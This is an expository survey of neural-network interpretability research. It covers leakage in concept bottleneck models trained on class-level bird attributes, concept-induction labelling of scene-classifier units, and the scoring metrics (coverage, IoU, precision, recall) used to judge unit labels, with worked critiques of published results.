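Researchers who work with the bird photograph collection usually called CUB have mostly dealt with unreliable annotators in a way that rules out comparisons within a class. The practice comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers that name a bird's species from its attribute scores alone. The attribute labels needed for training were noisy because the online workers who supplied them were not bird experts and some attributes were hard to tell apart. One worker might mark a belly as red while another, looking at the same species, chose "rufous", a reddish brown.

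Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wings". They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, leaving 112 attributes.

Majority voting is a sensible way to find out what colour a crow's wings usually are, because it averages out many individual mistakes. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report that it improves the trained classifiers' performance, but warn that it can harm fairness. It also erases real differences between photographs. If 60 of 100 photographs of a species show an attribute, the other 40 are wrongly labelled as showing it, and if only 40 show it, those 40 are wrongly labelled as lacking it. Koh and colleagues acknowledged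 that their approximation fails when part of the bird is out of sight and when males and females, or adults and young birds, look different.

The vote removes all variation in the attribute within a species, which sets *η_x* to 1 in Robinson's equation and makes the second term disappear. There are then no crows without black wings to compare with the rest, so anything that identifies the species predicts all of its attributes perfectly.

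Class-level labels are still common. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses them for both the birds and *Animals with Attributes 2*. These labels can list attributes that are not visible in a particular photograph. For a user study with two species of sparrow, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) left out photographs in which the relevant parts of the bird were hidden, because participants could not have checked the listed attributes.

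### What high accuracy means under these labels

The attribute scores of Koh and colleagues' classifiers disagreed with the class-level labels for only 3.1% to 3.4% of photograph-attribute pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue in their audit that this agreement is too high to come from detecting visible attributes alone. The annotators' original marks match the class-level labels for only about 82% of pairs, so a classifier that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score no higher. To do much better, it has to use cues to the species to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. A classifier that recognised every species and looked up its attributes would score 100% without examining any of those attributes in the photograph.

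The argument is strongest if most of the disagreements reflect what the photographs show. To the extent that they come from annotators' mistakes, a classifier that recognizes attributes more accurately than the annotators could exceed 82% using only what is visible in each image. In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the annotator marked an attribute as present but the class-level label marks it as absent. Hidden body parts cannot explain these cases. They must come from birds that differ from most of their species or from annotators who chose the wrong word, and the audit cannot determine how many are of each kind. Hidden parts could account for at most the remaining 36% or so of disagreements, or 6% to 7% of all pairs.

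In another of the audit's comparisons, Saralajew and colleagues tested three classifiers trained on class-level labels against the original marks for each photograph. The classifiers' predictions matched 80% to 81% of the marks. Copying the class-level labels would match 82%, so there is no sign that the classifiers had learned anything about individual photographs beyond what the species implies.

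When the researchers trained the classifiers on the original marks instead, two of the three agreed with the class-level labels (84%) more often than with the kind of label they had been trained on (80%). They may have learned to ignore the annotators' mistakes or to recognise the species. Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that the two sets of labels describe broadly the same attributes, and as a reason to train on the original marks.

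### How much the attributes say about the species

In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well species can be identified from the attributes alone. They trained several simple classifiers on only the annotator's yes/no marks for the 112 attributes, without the photographs. The best classifier named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers did not run this test with class-level labels, because a classifier could look up each species by its list of attributes.

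Classifiers that see the photographs, and are supposed to use the same attributes to name the species, are right far more often. With class-level labels, the two standard designs in the audit reached 72.6% and 76.9% accuracy. If the annotators' recorded attributes support only about 37%, the rest of the accuracy must come from information missing from those records.

That information may be legitimate. Saralajew and colleagues point out that their 37.5% comes from noisy marks by one annotator per photograph, and that a yes/no mark cannot record how curved a beak is or what shade of brown a wing is. A classifier could use such details and still be relying on beaks and wings. They therefore treat the figure as the middle of a "reference band", not an upper limit. An accuracy above 70% is a reason to look for other sources of information, but it does not prove that the attribute scores are unfounded.

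The design that reached 76.9% got some of its information about the species from outside the attribute scores, because it also passes extra numbers for each attribute to the stage that identifies the species. With the scores alone, a simple classifier could identify only 69.7% of the species, but the scores still held far more information about the species than the annotators' marks did.

To find out where it came from, the researchers limited how much of each 224-by-224-pixel photograph an attribute score could depend on. They trained these networks only to predict attributes, using class-level labels, and then tested how well the scores identified the species.

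| Area each score can use | Agreement with attribute labels | Species named correctly from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy comes with the first restriction, which leaves 43%, fairly close to the reference figure. This suggests that much of the information in the unrestricted scores came from outside the part of the bird they were named after. The smallest patches are harder to interpret, since nine pixels are too few to show the shape of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues also note that restricting the network's view required changing the network, which may have had other effects.

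Even a small patch can come from the wrong part of the bird. The 33-pixel network's body, wing and tail scores came mostly from the head, which is often the easiest part to recognise a species by. Blurring the head lowered the network's scores by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered them by only 0.135. A network can easily substitute one part for another when their attributes tend to occur together. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives the example of birds with grey wings, which tend to have grey tails.

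The clearest evidence that class-level labels contribute to the problem comes from training the 33-pixel network twice, once with each kind of label. The researchers checked how often the patch that produced a score lay close to the right part of the bird:

| Attribute describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
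| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The network design and attribute list were the same both times, so the labels probably explain the difference. With image-level labels, a head that identifies the species no longer predicts every attribute perfectly, so using the body or the wing improves the network's predictions more. But most body scores still depended on other parts of the image, as did almost all tail and leg scores, perhaps because tails and legs are small.

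The audit covers only one collection of photographs. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested several classifiers of this type on the same birds and on two other collections with labelled parts. They too found that a classifier can score well on both attributes and classes while its attribute scores depend on the wrong regions. One of their other tests measures "leakage", the information that a predicted attribute carries about the class beyond what the true attribute carries:

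*max(0, I(c; y) / H(y) − I(c\*; y) / H(y))*,

where *c* is the predicted attribute, *c\** is its label, *y* is the class, and *I* and *H* are the same measures of information and uncertainty as in the formula for sensitivity. This test has a blind spot when the labels are class-level. A classifier that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would make *c* identical to *c\**, and its leakage would be zero. Detecting that kind of shortcut takes a test that depends on the photograph, such as checking which region produced the score.

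## What happened when researchers labelled a scene classifier's units by the objects in its images?

Class-level attributes cannot show whether a unit's activity changes with the presence of a table from one kitchen photograph to the next, so some researchers start from a record of the objects in each photograph. Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues at Kansas State University have done this for a scene classifier in a series of studies, beginning with *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). Concept induction is a technique from formal logic in which a program takes examples that belong to a group and examples that do not, then searches for a description that fits only the members.

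The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 scenes in which annotators marked and named the objects. The researchers chose ten classes, including kitchen, bathroom, conference room, dining room, highway and street, partly because some of them share objects. They trained a convolutional network called ResNet50V2 to tell the ten apart, and it classified about 86% of validation photographs correctly. They then ran 1,370 photographs through it and recorded the activations of the 64 units in the last layer before the output, one number per unit for each photograph. The network never received the object annotations.

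### How the search works

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, set out the version of the method that later studies follow. For each unit, it has four steps:

1. Find the unit's highest activation over the 1,370 photographs.
2. Put every photograph that reaches at least 80% of this maximum into a positive set, *P*, and every photograph at 20% or less into a negative set, *N*. Leave out the rest.
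3. Match each object in the photographs to the entry with the same name in a hierarchy of about two million categories taken from Wikipedia.
4. Search for descriptions, such as "contains a skyscraper and a river", that fit the positive photographs but not the negative ones. Propose the one with the highest coverage.

The coverage of a description *E* is

*coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|*,

where *Z₁* is the set of positive photographs that the description fits, *Z₂* is the set of negative photographs that it does not fit, and the vertical bars count the photographs in a set. In other words, coverage is the share of photographs that the description sorts correctly.

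This score can mislead when negative photographs far outnumber positive ones. Suppose there are 10 positives and 990 negatives. If tables appear in all 10 positives and in 300 negatives, the coverage of "table" is (10 + 690) / 1,000, or 0.70. If a casserole appears in one positive and no negatives, the coverage of "casserole" is (1 + 990) / 1,000, or 0.991, although the label misses nine of the ten photographs it should explain. A label that fits none of the photographs, such as "submarine", would score 0.990.

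### Table, floor, window, ceiling

The first study used looser limits. Dalal and colleagues divided the photographs in three ways, one of which was to split them at half of the unit's maximum activation. They considered only the 29 units whose activation was above zero for more than half of the photographs. They collected the fifty best descriptions for each unit and reduced them to a list of distinct words.

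For unit 5, the best description was "contains a table", followed by floors and windows. The fifty descriptions reduced to fifteen words, which also included "ceiling", "chair", "lamp", "cabinet" and "painting", as well as "arm", "back" and "leg". We would expect this from co-occurrence, because most indoor photographs with a table also show a floor, and many show chairs and a window, so any of these objects sorts the photographs in much the same way. The other two ways of dividing the photographs gave similar lists, with additions such as walls and curtains.

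To test the lists, the researchers downloaded about 200 images per word from Google Images. Between 35% and 38% of the images for unit 5's words activated it, depending on how the researchers had divided the photographs. They pooled the images for all the words, so the result does not show whether images of tables activated the unit more often than images of windows. Some of the words probably also had a different meaning in the web search. In a list of indoor objects, "arm", "back" and "leg" are most likely parts of furniture, but a search for "arm" will mostly return human arms. Dalal and colleagues noticed a similar problem with "edifice", which returned pictures of a watch of that name.

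Eleven of the 29 units were active for over 90% of the images for their words, regardless of how the photographs were divided, and ten were active for under 1%. The high figures are weak evidence for the labels because the researchers did not compare them with figures for other words. A unit that is active for almost every image would score close to 100% with any list of words.

In an appendix to their next paper, Dalal and colleagues gave the same percentages for unit 5 and explained that these came from an "incompletely trained" network that had turned out to be a poor classifier. This makes the activation figures unreliable. The list of words is less affected, since tables and chairs appear together in photographs regardless of the network.

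### What counts as activating a unit

For the August 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues trained the network again and labelled each unit with only its top description. Fourteen of the 64 units were never active. For each of the other 50, the researchers searched Google Images for the label and collected up to 200 images. If the label had two parts, such as "road, car", they required both. They used 80% of the images to test the label and kept 20% for a later statistical comparison. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images also activated it.

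The paper's definition of "activate" cannot be right. Under that definition, an image activates a unit if it brings the unit to at least 80% of its maximum. Unit 1, labelled "crosswalk", has a maximum of 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72. The researchers report that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images in the later comparison reached it, and that the average activation for all 47 was 4.17. But if 43 images had reached 8.72, the average would have been at least 43 × 8.72 / 47, or 7.98.

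In the percentages below, an image should be taken to "activate" a unit if the activation is above zero, a much weaker condition than the 80% threshold in the 2023 paper. The later papers support this reading. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) removes the threshold from this part of the text but leaves it in the captions, and the conference version by Dalal and colleagues removes it from the captions too. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) prints the same percentages in columns headed ">0". The medians in the 2023 paper also fit this reading, since the median activation for images of other things is zero for exactly those units that fewer than half of such images activated.

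### Twenty confirmed labels

Twenty of the 50 labels passed the test. The table shows some that did and some that did not.

| Unit | Label | Coverage | Label's images that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% |
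| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| 58 | plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Coverage was above 0.96 for all 50 units, so it barely distinguished good labels from bad ones. The label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, yet only 3 of the label's 80 images activated the unit. For 11 of the 50 units, the label's images activated the unit less often than other images did.

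The imbalance between positive and negative photographs probably explains much of this. Few photographs are likely to approach a unit's maximum, and few contain both a plank and a casserole, so this description excludes nearly all the negatives whatever the unit detects. With a small positive set, the choice of rare object can then depend on chance. The web images were an independent test because they were not used to choose the label.

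### Why a significant difference is not enough

Dalal and colleagues then used held-out images to compare activations for each confirmed label with activations for the other 19. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the label's images rank higher than chance would explain. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of the 20 units. The exception was unit 0, "building", but the images for other labels included skyscrapers, which are buildings, so a difference was unusually hard to detect.

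A significant difference shows that a unit's activations tend to be higher for the label's images, but the unit may still not be specific to the label. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a large road), was active for 97.5% of the 40 images from a search for central reservations and for 85.4% of about 670 others. The probability of a difference in activations at least this large arising by chance was below 0.00001. But only 39 of the roughly 614 images that activated the unit came from that search. That is 6.4%, compared with 5.6% of all the images in the comparison, so the unit being active is almost no evidence that an image came from that search.

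The strength of the unit's activity is more informative. Its median activation was 8.08 for images of central reservations and 3.60 for other images. The test result implies that a random image of a central reservation would activate the unit more strongly than a random other image about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For unit 18, labelled "slope", the difference was also significant, but the corresponding figure is only about 60%. With several hundred images, a test can detect a difference too small to be useful for labelling.

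Central reservations in the other images cannot explain most of unit 43's activity. Some of those images showed roads and may have contained central reservations, but about half came from searches for household objects, such as soap dispensers and saucepans. Even if every outdoor image had activated the unit, about 70% of the household images must have done so as well.

The choice of comparison images also matters because any unit that responds to roads would respond more strongly to images with central reservations than to images of soap dispensers or saucepans. To show that the unit responds to central reservations in particular, the researchers would have needed to compare images of roads that have them with images of similar roads that do not.

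### Rival labels for the same unit

Unit 1's label, "crosswalk", is one of the better supported, but its coverage of 0.994 was barely above the 0.993 for "bushes", the third-ranked description. With at most 1,370 photographs, that is a difference of no more than two photographs. Some of the positive photographs also did not appear to show a crosswalk.

The web images separated the two labels much better. About 89% of crosswalk images activated the unit, compared with 48% of bush images. Many of the crosswalk images that didn't activate it were computer-generated, and one showed mostly sky. Some images from searches for central reservations, roads with cars, and fire hydrants also activated it. Dalal and colleagues suggested that other parts of the road may have triggered the unit, and noted that several of these images also contained bushes. The crosswalk label therefore fits better than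 the bush label, but the unit may respond to streets in general.

When the researchers repeated the procedure with the second- and third-ranked descriptions, more than one label passed for some units. For unit 3, both "night table" and "pillow" passed, and these often appear in the same bedrooms. "Skyscraper" and "hedgerow, hedge" both passed for unit 54, as did "central reservation" and "mountain" for unit 43. The differences were statistically significant for all six labels. A label can pass both tests without being the best description of the unit.

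Unit 62 failed when labelled "sideboard", with 21% of images activating it, but passed when labelled "buffet", with 84%. Both words can mean the same piece of furniture, but a web search for "buffet" is also likely to return pictures of tables covered with food, so the unit may respond to something about meals or dining rooms.

The 2024 comparison with GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, provides some support for this. Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in positive and negative photographs and asked for objects or a "general scenario" that distinguished them. GPT-4 often answered with a kind of place. The researchers then tested its labels with web images in the same way. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of the label's images that activated the unit, followed by the share of other images that did.

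| Unit | Label from concept induction | Label from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 88.7%, 28.9% | street scene: 92.1%, 29.9% |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster: 16.0%, 39.1% | kitchen: 86.6%, 51.7% |
| 49 | footboard, chain: 88.9%, 66.7% | bedroom: 95.8%, 36.1% |
| 62 | sideboard: 21.0%, 29.7% | dining room: 95.0%, 44.1% |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table: 88.5%, 16.4% | living room: 95.1%, 41.6% |

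The "other images" come from each method's own labels, so they differ between the two methods and small gaps mean little. For unit 1, the street label does about as well as the crosswalk label. For units 6, 49 and 62, the room is clearly the better description. Unit 41 is the best case for objects. Its label includes a coffee table, which makes it the closest of these units to the table detector in the example of offices and kitchens. Living rooms often activate it, but so do many images of other things, whereas few images outside the search for fireplaces with coffee tables activate it. The test does not show whether the coffee table matters or the fireplace alone would be enough.

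GPT-4's labels passed for 27 units, compared with 20 for concept induction, but Dalal and colleagues preferred concept induction because it produced more distinct labels and because a person can follow the logic behind each one. GPT-4 gave several units the same label, such as "street scene". Variety is useful if the labels are right, but the repeated labels may be correct, since several units may respond to streets. In a later article that brings the studies together, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) report that people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from concept induction, and explanations written by humans better than either.

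Concept induction can also only propose concepts that someone has recorded. The researchers acknowledged in 2023 that lines, round shapes, contrast or colours might cause some of the activity, and a list of objects includes none of these. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) addresses this limitation by recording each image's visual characteristics so that the search can use them.

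### Error margins

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had mostly examined how often a unit responds to the thing it is named after, and too rarely how often it responds to everything else. To address this problem of specificity, they defined a label's error margin as the percentage of images without the labelled thing that still activate the unit, and calculated it at four thresholds.

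| Unit and label | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, crosswalk | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 43, central reservation | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

Higher thresholds remove most false alarms, but they also remove correct detections, and the study's tables give the share of correct detections only for the lowest threshold. The earlier results allow a rough check for unit 1. The threshold with an error margin of 1.5% is 40% of the unit's maximum activation, or 4.36. The unit's median activation for crosswalk images was 4.13, so at that threshold it would miss at least half of the crosswalk images in the earlier comparison.

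The researchers also misinterpreted the error margin, which is the share of images without the object that still activate the unit. For unit 62 and "buffet", the margin is 12.4% at the 20% threshold, and they concluded that at most about 12.4% of detections would be wrong. The share of wrong detections can be much higher. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet. About 123 of the other 990 would activate the unit, so even if all ten buffet images did too, 123 of the 133 detections, or 92%, would be wrong. Gale and colleagues' monarch butterfly unit had the same problem.

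Combining units worked better than using a single one. Unit 22, labelled "skyscraper", was above zero for 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. Requiring units 22, 26, 54 and 63 all to be above zero cut the false alarms to 13% and still detected 81% of the skyscrapers. This fits the view that networks spread information over several units. But skyscraper is one of the ten classes, so training directly rewarded this distinction, as it did not for tables.

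To check the margins on different images, the researchers used 1,050 photographs from ADE20K. The existing annotations were incomplete, so they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to mark which of the labels applied to each photograph. They concluded that the margins from web images remained valid or even improved. That is mostly true at the lowest threshold, where the false-alarm rate was lower on ADE20K for 28 of the 33 labels. At the highest threshold, it was higher for 18 of the 33. The main text reports a significant overall decrease at that threshold (p < 0.05), but the appendix gives p = 0.058.

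A unit's false-alarm rate can depend on the images used to test it. When activations above 40% of the unit's maximum counted as detections, the crosswalk unit's false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% on web images to 9.8% on ADE20K. One likely reason is that ADE20K has many photographs of streets without crosswalks, which are easier to mistake for streets with crosswalks than pictures of pillows or saucepans are.

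### A second set of photographs

All the results so far come from one collection of photographs, which the researchers and their reviewers recognised as a limitation. Luca Bergamin, who reviewed the work for a journal, listed it along with the need for labelled data and the focus on single units. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler described the earlier evidence as a single example.

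In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with ten classes from SUN2012, another large collection of scenes. Nine classes were the same as before, and snowy mountains replaced conference rooms. They switched to InceptionV3 because it was the most accurate network on these photographs, and again labelled 64 units.

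This time, 32 labels passed the test with web images, and 29 of these also showed a significant difference. The three that did not were "cars" for unit 28, "plant" for unit 40 and "field" for unit 50. Sen Sarma and colleagues concluded that the method transfers to new data. Labels did pass at least as often as in the original study, although the increase is smaller if repeated labels count only once, from 19 distinct labels to 24.

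The same weaknesses also appeared in this network. The researchers kept back 20 images per label for the statistical comparison, and on these, five of the 32 confirmed labels fell below the 80% needed for confirmation. Nineteen of the 32 units were active for more than half of the images for other labels. The crosswalk unit was again one of the more specific, active for 95% of crosswalk images and 23% of others.

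Six of the 32 units received the label "snowy mountain", which is also the name of one of the ten classes. These units may detect snow-covered mountains, or they may combine many features that help the network choose that class, such as a bright sky and an absence of buildings. Web images of snowy mountains would activate the units in either case.

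## How are candidate labels scored, and which scores can be trusted?

Under coverage, every photograph that neither activates the unit nor fits the label counts in the label's favor. Three other common scores leave these photographs out. Suppose a researcher labels a unit by recording its activations on 1,000 photographs (the probing set), 100 of which contain a table. The unit is active for 80 photographs, and 60 of those contain a table.

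- Precision is the share of the active photographs that contain a table: 60 / 80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the photographs with a table that activate the unit: 60 / 100 = 0.60.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that activate the unit and contain a table, divided by the number that do at least one of the two: 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50.

Suppose "furniture" and "dining table" are also candidate labels for this unit:

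| Label | Photographs with it | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 400 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| table | 100 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| dining table | 30 | 27 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Precision favours broad labels and recall favours narrow ones, so a researcher who used only precision would choose "furniture" and one who used only recall would choose "dining table". IoU cannot exceed either precision or recall, so a label needs high values of both to score well. The F1 score, which also combines precision and recall, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and therefore ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

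### Network Dissection

The best-known use of IoU comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, who in 2017 applied it to pixels instead of whole photographs. They merged several collections of images in which people had outlined objects, parts of objects and materials, and called the result Broden. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
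2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all grid positions, over all the images, exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each label, count the marked pixels that lie inside an outline with that label. Divide by the number of pixels that are marked, inside such an outline, or both, adding up each count over the whole collection first.
5. Choose the label with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

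The cut-off of 0.04 is low, partly because the threshold marks so few pixels. If it marked 0.5% of all pixels and tables covered 2%, a unit could score at most 0.25, even if every marked pixel lay on a table. Marks scattered at random would score about 0.004. A unit that just passed would therefore score ten times the chance level, but only about 19% of its marked pixels would lie on tables. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak support for any one label.

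Outlines can separate a table from a chair elsewhere in the same image. If a photograph contains both, image-level labels mark both as present, so the unit's activity counts equally towards each. With outlines, activity over the chair raises the score for "chair" and lowers the score for "table", even if every photograph with a table also has a chair. This does not work for attributes that occupy the same pixels, such as "table" and "wood" when all the tables are wooden, or for kinds of scene, since Broden gives a scene label to the whole image. The location of the activity is also approximate, because each position in the grid depends on a wider area of the image.

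To check the labels, the researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 image regions that strongly activated each unit, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they used the 194 of 256 units for which workers had agreed with an earlier human description. The workers accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, which the researchers attributed to Broden having too few colours and textures. For one unit in a middle layer, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk". A crosswalk is a set of parallel lines, so a method with no label for lines could easily choose it.

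Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right things to label. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost, and the number of distinct labels that matched fell by 80%. This is good evidence that units don't match nameable things just because there are many labels to choose from, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit has the right label.

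Outlining objects by hand is expensive and limits the labels to whatever the annotators recorded. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the annotators with a model that outlines whatever a user names. For the strongest activations of a scene classifier's units, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones.

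### Formulas for units with several triggers

A unit that responds to monitors in offices and stoves in kitchens fits the formula "monitor OR stove" but no single label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection to search for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every formula would take too long, so the search keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each with every available label, and repeats with the ten best results.

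For 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. For example, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-label formula scored 0.17 and included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excluded football fields. The unit apparently responds to most sports fields, so "bullring" was far too narrow.

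Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% included unrelated things. In some of the meaningful combinations, the objects shared a visual property that Broden has no label for. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails. These interpretations depend on the researchers' judgement, and it is easier to find a theme in a list of objects when looking for one.

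Some of the rise in IoU was inevitable, because raising the length limit keeps every shorter formula available and so cannot lower the best possible score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that with no limit the highest attainable score would approach 1. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 labels, which gives about 12 billion possible three-label formulas, counting different orders separately. Some of these will fit coincidences in the probing set. If a unit happened to be active on a few photographs with fire hydrants, adding "OR fire hydrant" could raise the score even if something else in those photographs activated the unit.

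The usual protection against this is to score a label on images that weren't used to choose it, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this for units in language models. A second model predicts a unit's activations on new text from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

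The search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to guarantee finding the highest-scoring one, which differed from the earlier method's choice for 9%, 23% and 39% of units in three networks. The gains in IoU were small, but the formula's meaning could change. For one unit, the earlier method chose "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula with the same words was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Only the second formula implies that the unit responds to a steel sink, and a difference of 0.004 is weak evidence for choosing between the two.

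Another limitation is that the threshold keeps only a unit's strongest activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore divided each unit's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that weaker activations in one common kind of network tended to match general things such as scenes and buildings, while the strongest matched smaller and more specific objects. So "table" could be right for a unit's strongest activity and wrong for much of the rest. This matters for the office and kitchen example because a class average includes weak activations as well as strong ones.

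### The dispute over object detectors

Whether a network seems to have object detectors can depend on which score is used. Gale and colleagues studied a unit that looked selective for monarch butterflies in its top 60 images but much less so elsewhere. They also compared several measures on thousands of units in one object classifier.

One of the measures compares a unit's average activation for a class, *μ_A*, with its average for everything else, *μ_other*:

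*(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)*.

In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9 for some class, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images. A unit that averages 1.0 on a class and 0.05 on other images scores 0.9, even if most images of the class leave it inactive and a few activate it strongly.

Units did much worse on the stricter measures. Gale and colleagues set each unit's threshold just high enough to exclude every image from other classes, then measured the share of images from the unit's own class that still passed. The highest share for any unit was 8%. They also found the threshold that maximized each unit's "informedness", which is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of images from other classes that don't activate the unit. At that threshold, at least 96% of the images that activated each unit belonged to other classes.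 They call this a false-alarm rate, but that term more often means the share of images from other classes that activate the unit, which was far lower. Much of the 96% arises because each class is rare among the images, as with the monarch unit.

In another test, volunteers looked at images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object in the images for 59% of the output units, which had been trained to name objects, but for only 3% to 4% of units in two hidden layers. Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. None of these units reached a precision of 0.75 on its top 60 images, and at least one had a precision of zero. They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

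In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. Their main example is a scene classifier's unit 150, which they labelled "airplane". The network had learned to classify airfields, hangars and runways, but it was never given airplane labels. The unit's IoU with airplane outlines was 9.0%. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, two of them airplanes. A single threshold on the unit's activity separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so guessing scores 50%.

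These results are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% is equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. The monarch unit that Gale and colleagues declined to call a detector scored higher, with an informedness of 0.82, or a balanced accuracy of 91%. The airplane unit is more surprising, because the monarch unit's network had been trained to recognise monarchs. If the airplane unit's recall and specificity were both 85.6% and all 1,000 classes were equally common, about 0.6% of the images above its threshold would show an airplane.

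Treating "detector" as a matter of degree seems more useful for understanding a network, since later layers can combine many imperfect signals, and Bau and colleagues also found that disabling certain units made the network worse at recognizing particular scenes. But a graded detector's errors still need explaining. Gale and colleagues suggest that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is merely more common in monarchs than in other things. The same could be true of the airplane unit.

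### Two tests for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests of the scores. Both start with a label that describes a unit well and then corrupt it. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests.

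Applied to the unit that is active for 60 of 100 photographs with tables, the tests would give these scores on average:

| | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half the labels removed | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Twice as many labels | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Only IoU falls both when labels are randomly removed and when they are randomly added. Random removal leaves recall unchanged, because the share of labelled photographs that activate the unit stays the same. Random addition slightly raises precision, because some of the new labels go to photographs that activate the unit but previously lacked the label.

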